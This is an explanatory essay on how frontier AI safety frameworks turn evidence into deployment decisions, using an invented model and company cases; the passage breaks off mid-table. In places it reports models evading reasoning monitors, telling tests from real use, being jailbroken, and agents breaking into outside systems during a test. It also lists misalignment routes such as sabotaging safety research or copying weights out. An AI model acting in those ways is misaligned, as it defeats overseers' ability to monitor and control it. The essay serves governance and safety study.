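# How AI governance frameworks connect safety evidence to deployment decisions

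## The steps from safety evidence to a deployment decision

An AI governance framework is a set of rules and procedures for deciding whether a developer may continue training an AI model, use it in-house, sell access to it or publish it, and with what restrictions. Companies, standards bodies and governments all write them. Most of the dispute over them concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, because these might help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, or might escape their operators' control. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

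Deployment can be external, where a developer makes a model available to customers or the public, or internal, where the developer's own staff and systems use it. Internal deployment often comes first, so a company may be using its newest models well before outsiders hear of them.

Evidence about severe risks is slow to appear and hard to interpret. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma" because policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Companies face a smaller version of this dilemma at each release. In 2025, several companies tested new models, could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower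 the chance or severity of harm from a model, such as filters, access limits or security for its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The test results did not dictate the companies' decision, since a more cautious company could have held its model back after the same finding and a less cautious one could have released it unchanged.

### An invented model

Take a model M. M is invented, and so is every number attached to it.

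- Of 40 novices who use M with its safeguards switched off, 12 pass a test of planning a dangerous biological procedure. Of 40 who work without M, 4 pass.
- With the safeguards on, M withstands all 3,000 attempts by a red team, people whose job is to attack a system as a hostile user would, to obtain such help.
- The developer expects about 20,000 malicious attempts a year after release.

Two colleagues can read the same data correctly and still disagree about deployment, one wanting to stop because a pass rate has tripled and the other wanting to ship because the safeguards withstood 3,000 attacks. To make progress, they would need to know how many people who can plan the procedure could also carry it out in a laboratory, how closely real attackers resemble the red team, and how many people one success might kill. They would also have to agree on how much risk to accept, which tests cannot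 determine.

### Risk, and the general process for managing it

Safety engineers describe risk by the likelihood and severity of a harm, and *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines it the same way. *Risk management* (2018), the International Organization for Standardization's general standard (ISO 31000), defines risk more broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good effects as well as bad ones. The narrower definition is the right one for a model that might help kill people.

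M's result of 12 out of 40 measures a capability, not the likelihood or severity of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that evaluations focus on what a model can do, and their results alone cannot express risk. Developers still often use capability as a stand-in for risk. A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes such thresholds as "a proxy for risk". A proxy can be serviceable, but this one leaves out who wants to do harm, what else they would need, and what obstacles they face.

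The process in ISO (2018) is meant for any organisation and any kind of risk. Ziosi and colleagues divide it into five stages, which for M would go roughly like this:

1. Planning. The developer settles what it is assessing and fixes its criteria for how much risk it will take, preferably before any results come in.
2. Identification. It looks for sources of harm and the events they could lead to. A novice might extract a working plan; a thief might copy the weights.
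3. Analysis. It estimates how likely each event is and how bad the consequences would be, from the novice trial, the red-team results and whatever else it has.
4. Evaluation. It compares those estimates with the criteria.
5. Mitigation. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards, then analyses and evaluates again.

Risk managers distinguish inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, from residual risk, the level with safeguards in place. The release decision depends on residual risk. M's novice trial helps estimate the inherent risk, and the red-team results help estimate how much of it the safeguards remove. Under ISO's process, the organisation checks whether each measure worked, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and repeats the process if it is not.

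Evaluation can lead to decisions other than yes or no. The outcomes in ISO's guidance include doing nothing further, considering new measures, keeping existing ones, studying the risk more closely, and reconsidering the objective. M's developer could reconsider its objective and decide that it has no business case for a model that answers any questions about pathogens.

### The chain, link by link

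ISO wrote its process for an organisation managing its own affairs. Releasing a frontier model puts people outside the developer at risk, so the process must also include people who can check the developer and, if necessary, stop it. The full process has eight steps, covering scope and threat models, evidence, confidence, an acceptance criterion, the decision-maker, conditions of release, monitoring, and enforcement.

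A threat model is a plausible path from a model's abilities to serious harm. The three that METR found most often in developers' frameworks are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up every other danger. For M, a novice might get past the safeguards, obtain a plan, buy materials, carry out the procedure and release the weapon. Writing the path down shows where it could break and what the developer has not tested. M's trial used novices, so the developer can learn almost nothing from it about trained biologists, and red-teaming the hosted version of M doesn't test what a thief could do with a copy of the weights.

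The evidence then has to match the threat model. For M, it consists of a capability test and a test of safeguards, and a developer could add records of how people used earlier models, reports of past incidents, or experts' estimates. The result of a capability test depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. If testers use weak prompts, few tools or a version trained to refuse, the model scores low but is no less dangerous. METR gives the example of an ability hidden behind refusals that someone later reaches with a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the model's training. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability can go undetected before release.

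Confidence is how strongly the evidence supports the claim that somebody wants to rest on it, and a developer can express it in words or as a probability. M's figures are less certain than they look. The difference between the two groups of novices is 20 percentage points, but with only 40 people in each, a conventional 95% interval runs from about 3 points to about 37. Zero failures in 3,000 attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as about 1 in 1,000 (the rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of trials). At that rate, attackers making 20,000 attempts a year would get the help about 20 times. This estimate assumes that real attackers behave like the red team, which nobody can tell from the red team's results.

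*The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026), a proposal for grading evidence, takes as its basic quantity the confidence that a decision *D* is warranted given evidence *E*, rather than confidence in a model. Two hospitals can run the same diagnostic system and observe the same outcomes, but only the one with traceable, verifiable and calibrated evidence can defend its deployment. I think tying confidence to the decision best explains why M's file could justify a trial with fifty vetted laboratories but not a worldwide launch.

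An acceptance criterion sets the evidence or level of risk that is good enough to proceed. Aviation's is strict. Ziosi and colleagues recount that US guidance limits the probability of failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. Whether M passes depends on the rule chosen. It passes if the rule is that a red team must find no way through, but fails if the developer must show fewer than one expected success a year, because the data don't rule out 20.

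Some developers base the rule on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what other available models already create. Marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. If the 40 novices without M had been free to use a rival's model, and 11 of them had passed instead of 4, M's marginal risk would look tiny, although novices with M would be as capable as before. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each developer compares itself with the last release and the total risk rises unnoticed. They also describe safety margins, which the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires. With a safety margin, the developer stops short of its limit to allow for weak elicitation, later gains in ability and safeguards that fail.

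Someone then has to decide whether to deploy the AI system. This could be a chief executive, a board or a public authority. ISO makes top management accountable for managing risk and oversight bodies accountable for overseeing it, and calls for named individuals with the authority to act. The decision-maker normally receives a document, such as a safety case or a risk report. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer assesses the risks of its models and explains its decision to proceed. Outsiders may check the work behind either document. They include auditors, testers with limited access, and embedded assessors, who have access close to that of an employee. Some laws and standards call for a conformity assessment, a formal check that a product or organisation meets their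 requirements.

M's developer could limit the release by opening M to vetted laboratories first, blocking biological questions for everyone else, or offering M only through its own servers. METR notes that deployment safeguards work only while the weights stay securely in the developer's possession. If the developer published the weights, anyone with a copy could try to remove M's safeguards, and the 3,000 failed attacks would then be little evidence that M is safe.

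Monitoring can lead the developer to reconsider the decision after release. The 20,000 attempts a year are a forecast, and the developer should return to its analysis if the logs contain 200,000 attempts, or one that worked. EU law distinguishes two ways of undoing a release. Withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall takes back or disables a system that users already have.

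A developer can skip steps in its own framework unless the law requires it to follow them. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management initiatives were still voluntary in early 2026, though a few jurisdictions were making some practices legal requirements. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

### What developers' frameworks contain

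METR's survey breaks the twelve frameworks into nine common elements. The last column places each on the chain.

| Element | What it covers | Frameworks, of 12 | Link in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that pose severe risk and require new safeguards | 9 | Threat models, acceptance criterion |
| Model weight security | Protection of the weights against theft | 11 | Conditions of release, and of development before it |
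| Deployment mitigations | Measures against misuse, such as refusals and monitoring of outputs | 12 | Conditions of release |
| Conditions for halting deployment | No deployment until adequate safeguards exist | 9 | Acceptance criterion, decision |
| Conditions for halting development | No further development until adequate safeguards exist | 8 | Acceptance criterion, decision |
| Full capability elicitation | Tests that do not underestimate the model | 7 | Evidence, confidence |
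| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When to test, before and after deployment | 9 | Evidence, monitoring |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight of the policy | 12 | Decider, enforcement |
| Policy updates | Periodic revision of the framework | 12 | Monitoring, applied to the framework itself |

These counts record only whether a framework contains an element, so a vague promise of oversight counts the same as a detailed one. METR itself stresses that the policies differ substantially. The pattern is still suggestive, because every framework has safeguards but only seven commit to the elicitation a developer would use to work out how strong those safeguards need to be. None of the nine elements is a required level of confidence, so a developer could have all nine and still have no rule for deciding whether 3,000 clean attempts are enough.

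### Where the views part

People can accept every link in this chain and still disagree about M. They may disagree about what counts as good enough, which could be a capability below some threshold, a persuasive argument, a risk below a numerical limit, or a risk no worse than that of competitors' models. They may also disagree about who should decide, since the company that profits from release also knows the model best, and a government that could refuse permission may know it least. Other open questions are who checks the evidence, how much access they get, and who pays them. People may also disagree about whether all this must happen before further training, before the developer's own staff start using M, just before public release, or repeatedly for as long as anyone can access M.

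## The case for capability thresholds set in advance

A developer can settle some of these disagreements before the model exists. It names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, decides which safeguards each one requires, and publishes both while its models are still well short of those abilities. METR proposed this in 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policy", and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR with the idea. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy that September and followed this approach until it changed the policy in 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind still use the approach, and the Frontier Model Forum treats thresholds as a basic component of a framework.

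The main argument for setting capability thresholds in advance is that by the day of release, the developer has paid for the training run, customers are waiting, and a rival may be about to ship. Anyone who wants a delay then has to argue that the danger outweighs these pressures, using evidence that a motivated colleague can read either way. If the company has already promised not to release a model past a certain capability threshold without certain protections, they only have to settle whether the model has reached it. Management can still change the promise, but it has to do so in public.

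The promise also requires little of a developer until danger is near. METR argued in 2023 that people who expect catastrophe soon and people who find the worry premature could sign the same policy, because the second group expects never to have to act on it. If M had raised the novices' pass rate by only one point, its developer would have had no extra obligations. The developer also knows what to prepare for, which matters because protecting weights against capable thieves takes a long time. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), work on safeguards starts once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding that it has.

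Finally, thresholds set in advance give outsiders something to check. A journalist could not show that a company had broken a promise to act responsibly, but could show that it had left out the safeguards on its own list when it sold a model that helps novices produce known pathogens. Where the law requires developers to follow their published frameworks, as California's does, a regulator could show this too.

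Setting capability thresholds in advance works only if people can tell when a model has reached one and the developer has worked out how it will respond.

### How three companies built it

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for handling pathogens. ASL-1 was for systems that posed no serious risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for the chatbots of 2023, which could produce some dangerous information, but the information was either unreliable or available through a search engine. A model belonged in ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed low-level autonomous abilities. Anthropic put off defining ASL-4, and promised to pause training if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' capabilities.

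In October 2024 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to define capability thresholds separately from the protections they required. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed ASL-3 protections against both misuse and theft of its weights. If staff could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, they had to treat it as having crossed. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

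OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it creates a new kind of route to severe harm with no ready precedent. The company defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Area | High | Critical |
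|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
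| AI self-improvement | Is worth a strong mid-career engineer to every OpenAI researcher, against a 2024 baseline | Fully automates AI research; one sign is a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

A High model needs security controls during development and adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical in any of the three areas, OpenAI requires further development to halt until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

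OpenAI starts with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score set beforehand as a sign that the model may have crossed a capability threshold. Staff can add "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or red-teaming by experts. The results go in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can determine whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for more evidence. If the model has crossed it, staff also write a Safeguards Report describing the ways severe harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and what risk remains. The group then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. The advisory group can't block a decision, since leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and may decide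 without it.

OpenAI also made an exception for marginal risk. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, that it announces the change, and that it stays more protective than the rival. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that experts were split over the new version. The exception is defensible as a calculation of marginal risk, but it weakens OpenAI's promise in the situation the promise was made for.

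The main thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, now at version 3.1, are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without mitigations. Google DeepMind (2025) describes using early-warning evaluations to detect when a model is approaching a level, then a wider assessment that ends in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. Crossing a level therefore starts an assessment without determining its outcome.

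*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, published in April 2026, added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, which call for proportionate assessment and mitigation once a risk is significant but short of critical. It also raised the security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The lower tier is a sensible fix because, with only one threshold, two models that no test can tell apart could fall on either side of it, and one would face every requirement while the other faced none.

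The companies don't agree on what to track. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, saying it did not fit the criteria for severe harm. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a capability level for harmful manipulation.

### Anthropic activates ASL-3, May 2025

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, which it released on 22 May 2025. In one Anthropic trial, people spent up to two days drafting a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed averaged 63%, about two and a half times as much. Those who had Claude Sonnet 4 instead, a smaller model released the same day, averaged 42%.

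Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it had ruled this out for every earlier model. Under its policy, that was enough to apply ASL-3 protections, even without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2.

Anthropic's protections against misuse were narrow. It ran classifiers, which are separate AI models that watch inputs and outputs in real time, to block material useful for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks. To protect the model's weights, it required two people to authorise access and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them, so that a thief would need longer and be easier to catch.

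Anthropic had all this ready on launch day, which is good evidence for the planning argument because the company had known for more than a year and a half roughly what it would need. It is weaker evidence that a threshold can restrain a company, since Opus 4 still went on sale and most customers would hardly have noticed the difference.

### OpenAI designates Astra as Critical, September 2026

OpenAI's decision took longer and was more disruptive. In the summer of 2026, agents running a cybersecurity test on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A different model, Astra, was not involved, but its test results were also alarming. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal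 work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

By 18 August, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the largest planned training run was still on hold, and that the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. According to Fortune's *OpenAI said it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety. OpenAI attributes the slowdown to both the threshold and the Hugging Face break-in.

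OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) made the formal designation on 1 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives most of the evidence. The strongest evidence comes from trials in which experts gave Astra a goal and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra produced a working attack on a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours. It used previously unknown flaws in both cases.

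An outside testing company, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in finding and exploiting real flaws, against 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI still declared that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. The definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so a company that wanted to avoid that conclusion could have argued that a browser and an operating system aren't many, or that Irregular's results didn't settle the question.

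Its Safety Advisory Group then made a recommendation and its leadership judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, on conditions that varied with the user:

- Ordinary users got a model that refuses most offensive work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit under the default safeguards.
- A small group of testers got access for advanced security work first, with a programme for vetted defenders, Daybreak Blue, to widen afterwards. Under Daybreak Blue's settings the completion rate rose to 92%.
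- Accounts that looked risky got a stricter version that refuses most work with both defensive and offensive uses.
- A monitor reads Astra's reasoning and actions when it uses tools, and can pause or end many tasks that look unauthorised. OpenAI warns that the monitor may miss things or act too late.

Four outside red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and the company added defences against them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a weakness in the last of the four conditions: Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, and can sometimes evade the monitors when testers instruct it to.

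The trigger worked well here, but OpenAI had no planned response. The 2025 framework described security controls for High but left the Critical standard for later, noting that OpenAI expected to update the document before it had any Critical model. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still under way. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August and designated Astra four days later, using the old definitions. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* showed that the company was still working on a framework for documenting the safety of training runs. OpenAI had defined the trigger more than a year ahead but put together the response in under four weeks, with a flagship product waiting, which is what thresholds set in advance were supposed to prevent.

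### When the trigger lies inside the margin of error

Suppose M's developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model that raises novices' pass rate by at least 25 percentage points. M's measured gain is 20 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 37, so the trial neither shows that M has crossed the threshold nor rules it out.

Whether M counts as having crossed the trigger depends on how the rule treats uncertainty in the estimate. If the developer compares its best estimate with the trigger, M has not crossed, because 20 is below 25. If somebody has to prove that M crossed, M still doesn't count as crossing, because the interval reaches down to 3. But if the developer has to prove that M did not cross, M counts as having crossed, because the interval reaches up to 37. Anthropic's old policy came closest to this last rule, and OpenAI acted on it in August 2026.

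With 4 of the 40 unaided novices passing, the result would by the same calculation be inconclusive if anywhere from 8 to 21 of the 40 who used M passed. The developer could exclude a 25-point gain only at 7 passes or fewer, and establish one only at 22 or more. A larger trial would reduce the margin of error, but getting it down to 5 points at these pass rates would take about 460 people in each group, and few developers will run a trial of that size between finishing a model and shipping it.

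The burden of proof also affects how hard a developer will try to find out whether its model is dangerous. If safeguards apply only after someone proves danger, the developer benefits from a small, sloppy trial, because the confidence interval will almost always be too wide to prove anything. If the developer must prove safety, such a trial leaves the safeguards in place, so the developer has a reason to pay for a better one. For a harm as severe as a biological attack, this is a strong argument for putting the burden on the developer, even though some harmless models will be restricted unnecessarily.

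To handle M, a framework therefore has to specify the measure as well as the number. M's gain of 20 points also tripled the unaided rate, so the same data would have met a trigger set at "three times the unaided rate". The framework also needs a confidence level and a rule for who bears the burden of proof when results are uncertain. It should set out what happens until the uncertainty is resolved. For M, that would mean applying the stronger safeguards at once, testing further by a fixed date, and lifting the safeguards only if the new results exclude a 25-point gain. The framework should also name the person who decides and require that person to publish the reasons, because a reader who sees only "below threshold" can't tell a gain of 2 points from a gain of 20.

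Treating model M as having crossed the capability threshold doesn't forbid its release, but the developer still has to compare M's safeguards with the standard it promised. That standard also needs to be numerical. If the developer promised only "robust" safeguards, two colleagues would still argue over whether 3,000 failed attacks are enough, as they did before the framework existed.

### Vague thresholds, and the reward for not crossing them

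Critics object that the thresholds are too vague to bind anyone. OpenAI's definitions depend on what counts as "meaningful" help and "many" systems, and its staff decide by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, with test scores as one input. A determined company could interpret such wording to fit most results.

The argument against precise triggers is that they can give the wrong answer. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. But on one task it failed with the flaw it had been given and succeeded by using a different one it remembered. A rule tied to the score would have counted memory as skill. In biology, four tests bear on the High level, and Astra beat the indicative threshold on three. It passed one of those three, with 90% against a threshold of 80%, only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating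 the model. Without that adjustment, it scored 63%. OpenAI thinks two of the three tests may have become too easy to be informative. It treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution, which seems right, but no simple formula would have reached that answer for good reasons.

But outsiders can't easily check this kind of judgement. Four other tests bear on the Critical level in biology, and Astra stayed below the threshold on all of them. OpenAI introduced three of the four in the same document that reported Astra's scores. It set those thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls them preliminary. It was already working on replacements for its older tests before it began testing Astra, so there's no particular reason to suspect that it set the thresholds to keep Astra below them. But readers have to trust the company on this, which an advance commitment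 is supposed to make unnecessary. If OpenAI published each test and its indicative threshold before it had the results, and explained any later departure from them, it could still use its judgement and outsiders could see when it had done so.

A second complaint is that companies have an incentive not to find that a threshold has been crossed. Declaring it crossed brings delay, expense and annoyed customers, all of which a company avoids if it finds its model just short of the line, and the people who make the finding work for the company. Their independence is a current issue at OpenAI. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that the company had spread its Preparedness team's work across other teams, and quotes OpenAI's denial that it had disbanded the team.

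Defenders of thresholds set in advance can point out that Anthropic and OpenAI both acted before they had proof, and that OpenAI later declared the higher level even though Irregular's results gave it plausible grounds not to. When developers bear the burden of proof, they gain much less by staying quiet, because uncertainty triggers the same safeguards as a confirmed capability. Lower tiers like Google DeepMind's also help, because developers gain less by landing just under a threshold when obligations rise in steps.

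These are still only two cases, both from companies that had chosen to make strong promises. Of the twelve companies in METR's survey, Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had no condition for halting development. Anthropic and OpenAI could also keep their promises without much sacrifice when a threshold was crossed. Neither faced the harder case of a finished model whose safeguards fall short of the promised standard, with no fix expected soon and a competitor already selling something similar. Anthropic had its protections ready on launch day, and OpenAI judged Astra's sufficient within four weeks of its first warning.

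## The case for published risk assessments and company judgement

Anthropic rewrote its policy because it expected to face that harder case. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, drops the implied promise to stop if safeguards fall short of a standard the company set years earlier. Anthropic now assesses the overall risk from its models every few months, decides whether to continue, and publishes its reasons.

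This change rests on the view that nobody can write good requirements several model generations ahead. A developer that guesses wrong has committed itself to spending heavily on the wrong safeguard, or to stopping when stopping does no good. On this view, it should judge each situation on the evidence available at the time and let outsiders challenge its reasoning.

### Why Anthropic gave up fixed requirements

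When it announced version 3, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

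A developer can handle this ambiguity internally by applying safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic did in 2025. But Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other developers to act, and being unable to rule out that a model has reached one is a weak argument for action.

The next set of protections would also have been far more burdensome. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years its models would reach thresholds that called for protecting the model weights against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting deployment so tightly that the effect would be similar.

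In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says that society should care about the total risk from all developers, and it thinks pausing alone would be a mistake. If one developer paused while others trained and deployed models with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. It concedes that the situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

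The argument depends on what others would do during a pause. Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat it as an opportunity. He also expects a proposal to slow down to be more credible from a company that is winning than from one that has dropped out. He argues that in the political climate of early 2026, a company that paused to raise the alarm would look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in future, but doubts that anyone can define the circumstances well enough to commit to one now.

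These are forecasts about politics and competitors, and Anthropic has a large commercial interest in believing them. They could still be right, but they are much harder to check than a test score. A company that expected the opposite reaction would have good reason to keep the pause.

Karnofsky's other main argument is that the old policy made it harder to assess risks honestly. A finding that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop development. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. Critics of thresholds outside the company make the same complaint. Karnofsky would remove the automatic requirement to stop, so that staff can describe a risk without halting development. This should help, although a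 company that sells models still has commercial reasons to describe them as safe.

Karnofsky also thinks that companies work harder towards targets they can reach. Anthropic built strong filters against biological misuse partly because its policy required them and the goal turned out to be feasible. Preparing for the next level felt less urgent because staff could only try projects that were unlikely to succeed, or improve security gradually and hope. Karnofsky compares this to running five kilometres, which he does faster when he aims for a personal record than for a world record. Version 3 of the policy therefore adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable and grades itself on. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of them, including launching "moonshot" research projects on security.

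### Marginal risk when two companies reason alike

The collective action argument relies on marginal risk. Suppose again that 12 of 40 novices pass with M, 11 with a rival's model and 4 with neither. If those rates are exact, M's developer would prevent very little by withholding it, because 11 would still pass with the rival's model. The rival can reason the same way, since 12 would still pass if it withdrew its model and M stayed on sale. The number returns to 4 only if both models are withdrawn. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its own model adds little risk, even though three times as many novices can plan the procedure with both models available as with neither.

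This is why Anthropic presents its stricter standards as recommendations for the whole industry. It would like third parties to decide which frontier developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough. Until then, it promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risks from competitors' models.

Version 3.4 of the policy, effective from 8 July 2026, adds duties that apply when Anthropic judges that risk across the industry is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. It must then publish what it knows about competitors' abilities and safeguards, explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. OpenAI's exception for marginal risk requires it to stay more protective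 than the rival it is responding to, whereas Anthropic's sets no minimum beyond the protections it has promised to maintain whatever others do.

### What version 3.4 requires

Version 3.4 keeps its thresholds, but crossing one no longer triggers a fixed list of safeguards. The thresholds cover help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, automated research, and misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, meaning systems that pursue ends their developers did not intend. For each threshold, Anthropic sets out its own plans, then recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. For known weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Security against well-resourced attackers, including states, appears only in the recommendations to the industry.

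A risk report covers every model on public release. It also covers internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any model in an earlier report, and in any case those that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. For each one Anthropic must give:

- the threat models and how it chose them
- the evidence on what the model can do and how it behaves
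- the safeguards in place and how well they work
- the residual risk from each threat, and an overall assessment
- whether the benefits justify the risks, and why
- what it has changed since the last report, including safeguards that lapsed and roadmap goals it missed

The report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic's own experts draft it, and colleagues check it for weaknesses. At least 200 employees receive an unredacted copy. The public version can leave out trade secrets and information that might help an attacker, but Anthropic must disclose each omission.

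Approval starts with Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, have a larger role in some cases.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| Regular report, every three to six months | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve it, then inform the board and the Trust |
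| Marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to proceed | The board and the Trust must also approve the report |
| Public release of a model significantly more capable than those already analysed | Publish an analysis of that model without waiting for the next report |
| An internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research | Publish an analysis within 30 days of reaching that conclusion |
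| A report covers a model past the automated research threshold and has significant redactions | Obtain a full review from at least one outside reviewer |
| The Trust asks for a review | Obtain an outside review, public or private |

An outside reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must not depend on companies like it for its survival. The Trust approves the reviewer, who can see everything the law allows Anthropic to share. Anthropic asks the reviewer to publish comments on the reasoning, the level of risk and whether the redactions were fair within 30 days.

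### How the August 2026 report reaches its conclusion

Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on 14 August 2026. Its misalignment section covers Mythos 5 and "Model 2", an internal model that Anthropic rated slightly more capable overall. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a LessWrong post, explains how that section works.

Anthropic first lists eight routes by which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. For instance, a model could deliberately do poor safety research, tamper with its successors' training, or copy its weights to outside computers. Anthropic then distinguishes harm through these routes from harm through routes it hasn't thought of, and misalignment that arises by itself from misalignment that somebody engineers. It makes eight numbered claims, and in claims 7 and 8 it says that the unlisted routes and deliberate engineering add little risk.

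The rest of the argument concerns misalignment that arises by itself and acts through the listed routes. Anthropic divides this into three kinds and, in effect, multiplies three quantities for each:

*risk = chance that it is present × harm if nothing stops it × chance that nothing stops it*

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it is present | Harm if nothing stops it | Chance that nothing stops it |
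|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (claim 2) | Low (claim 5) |
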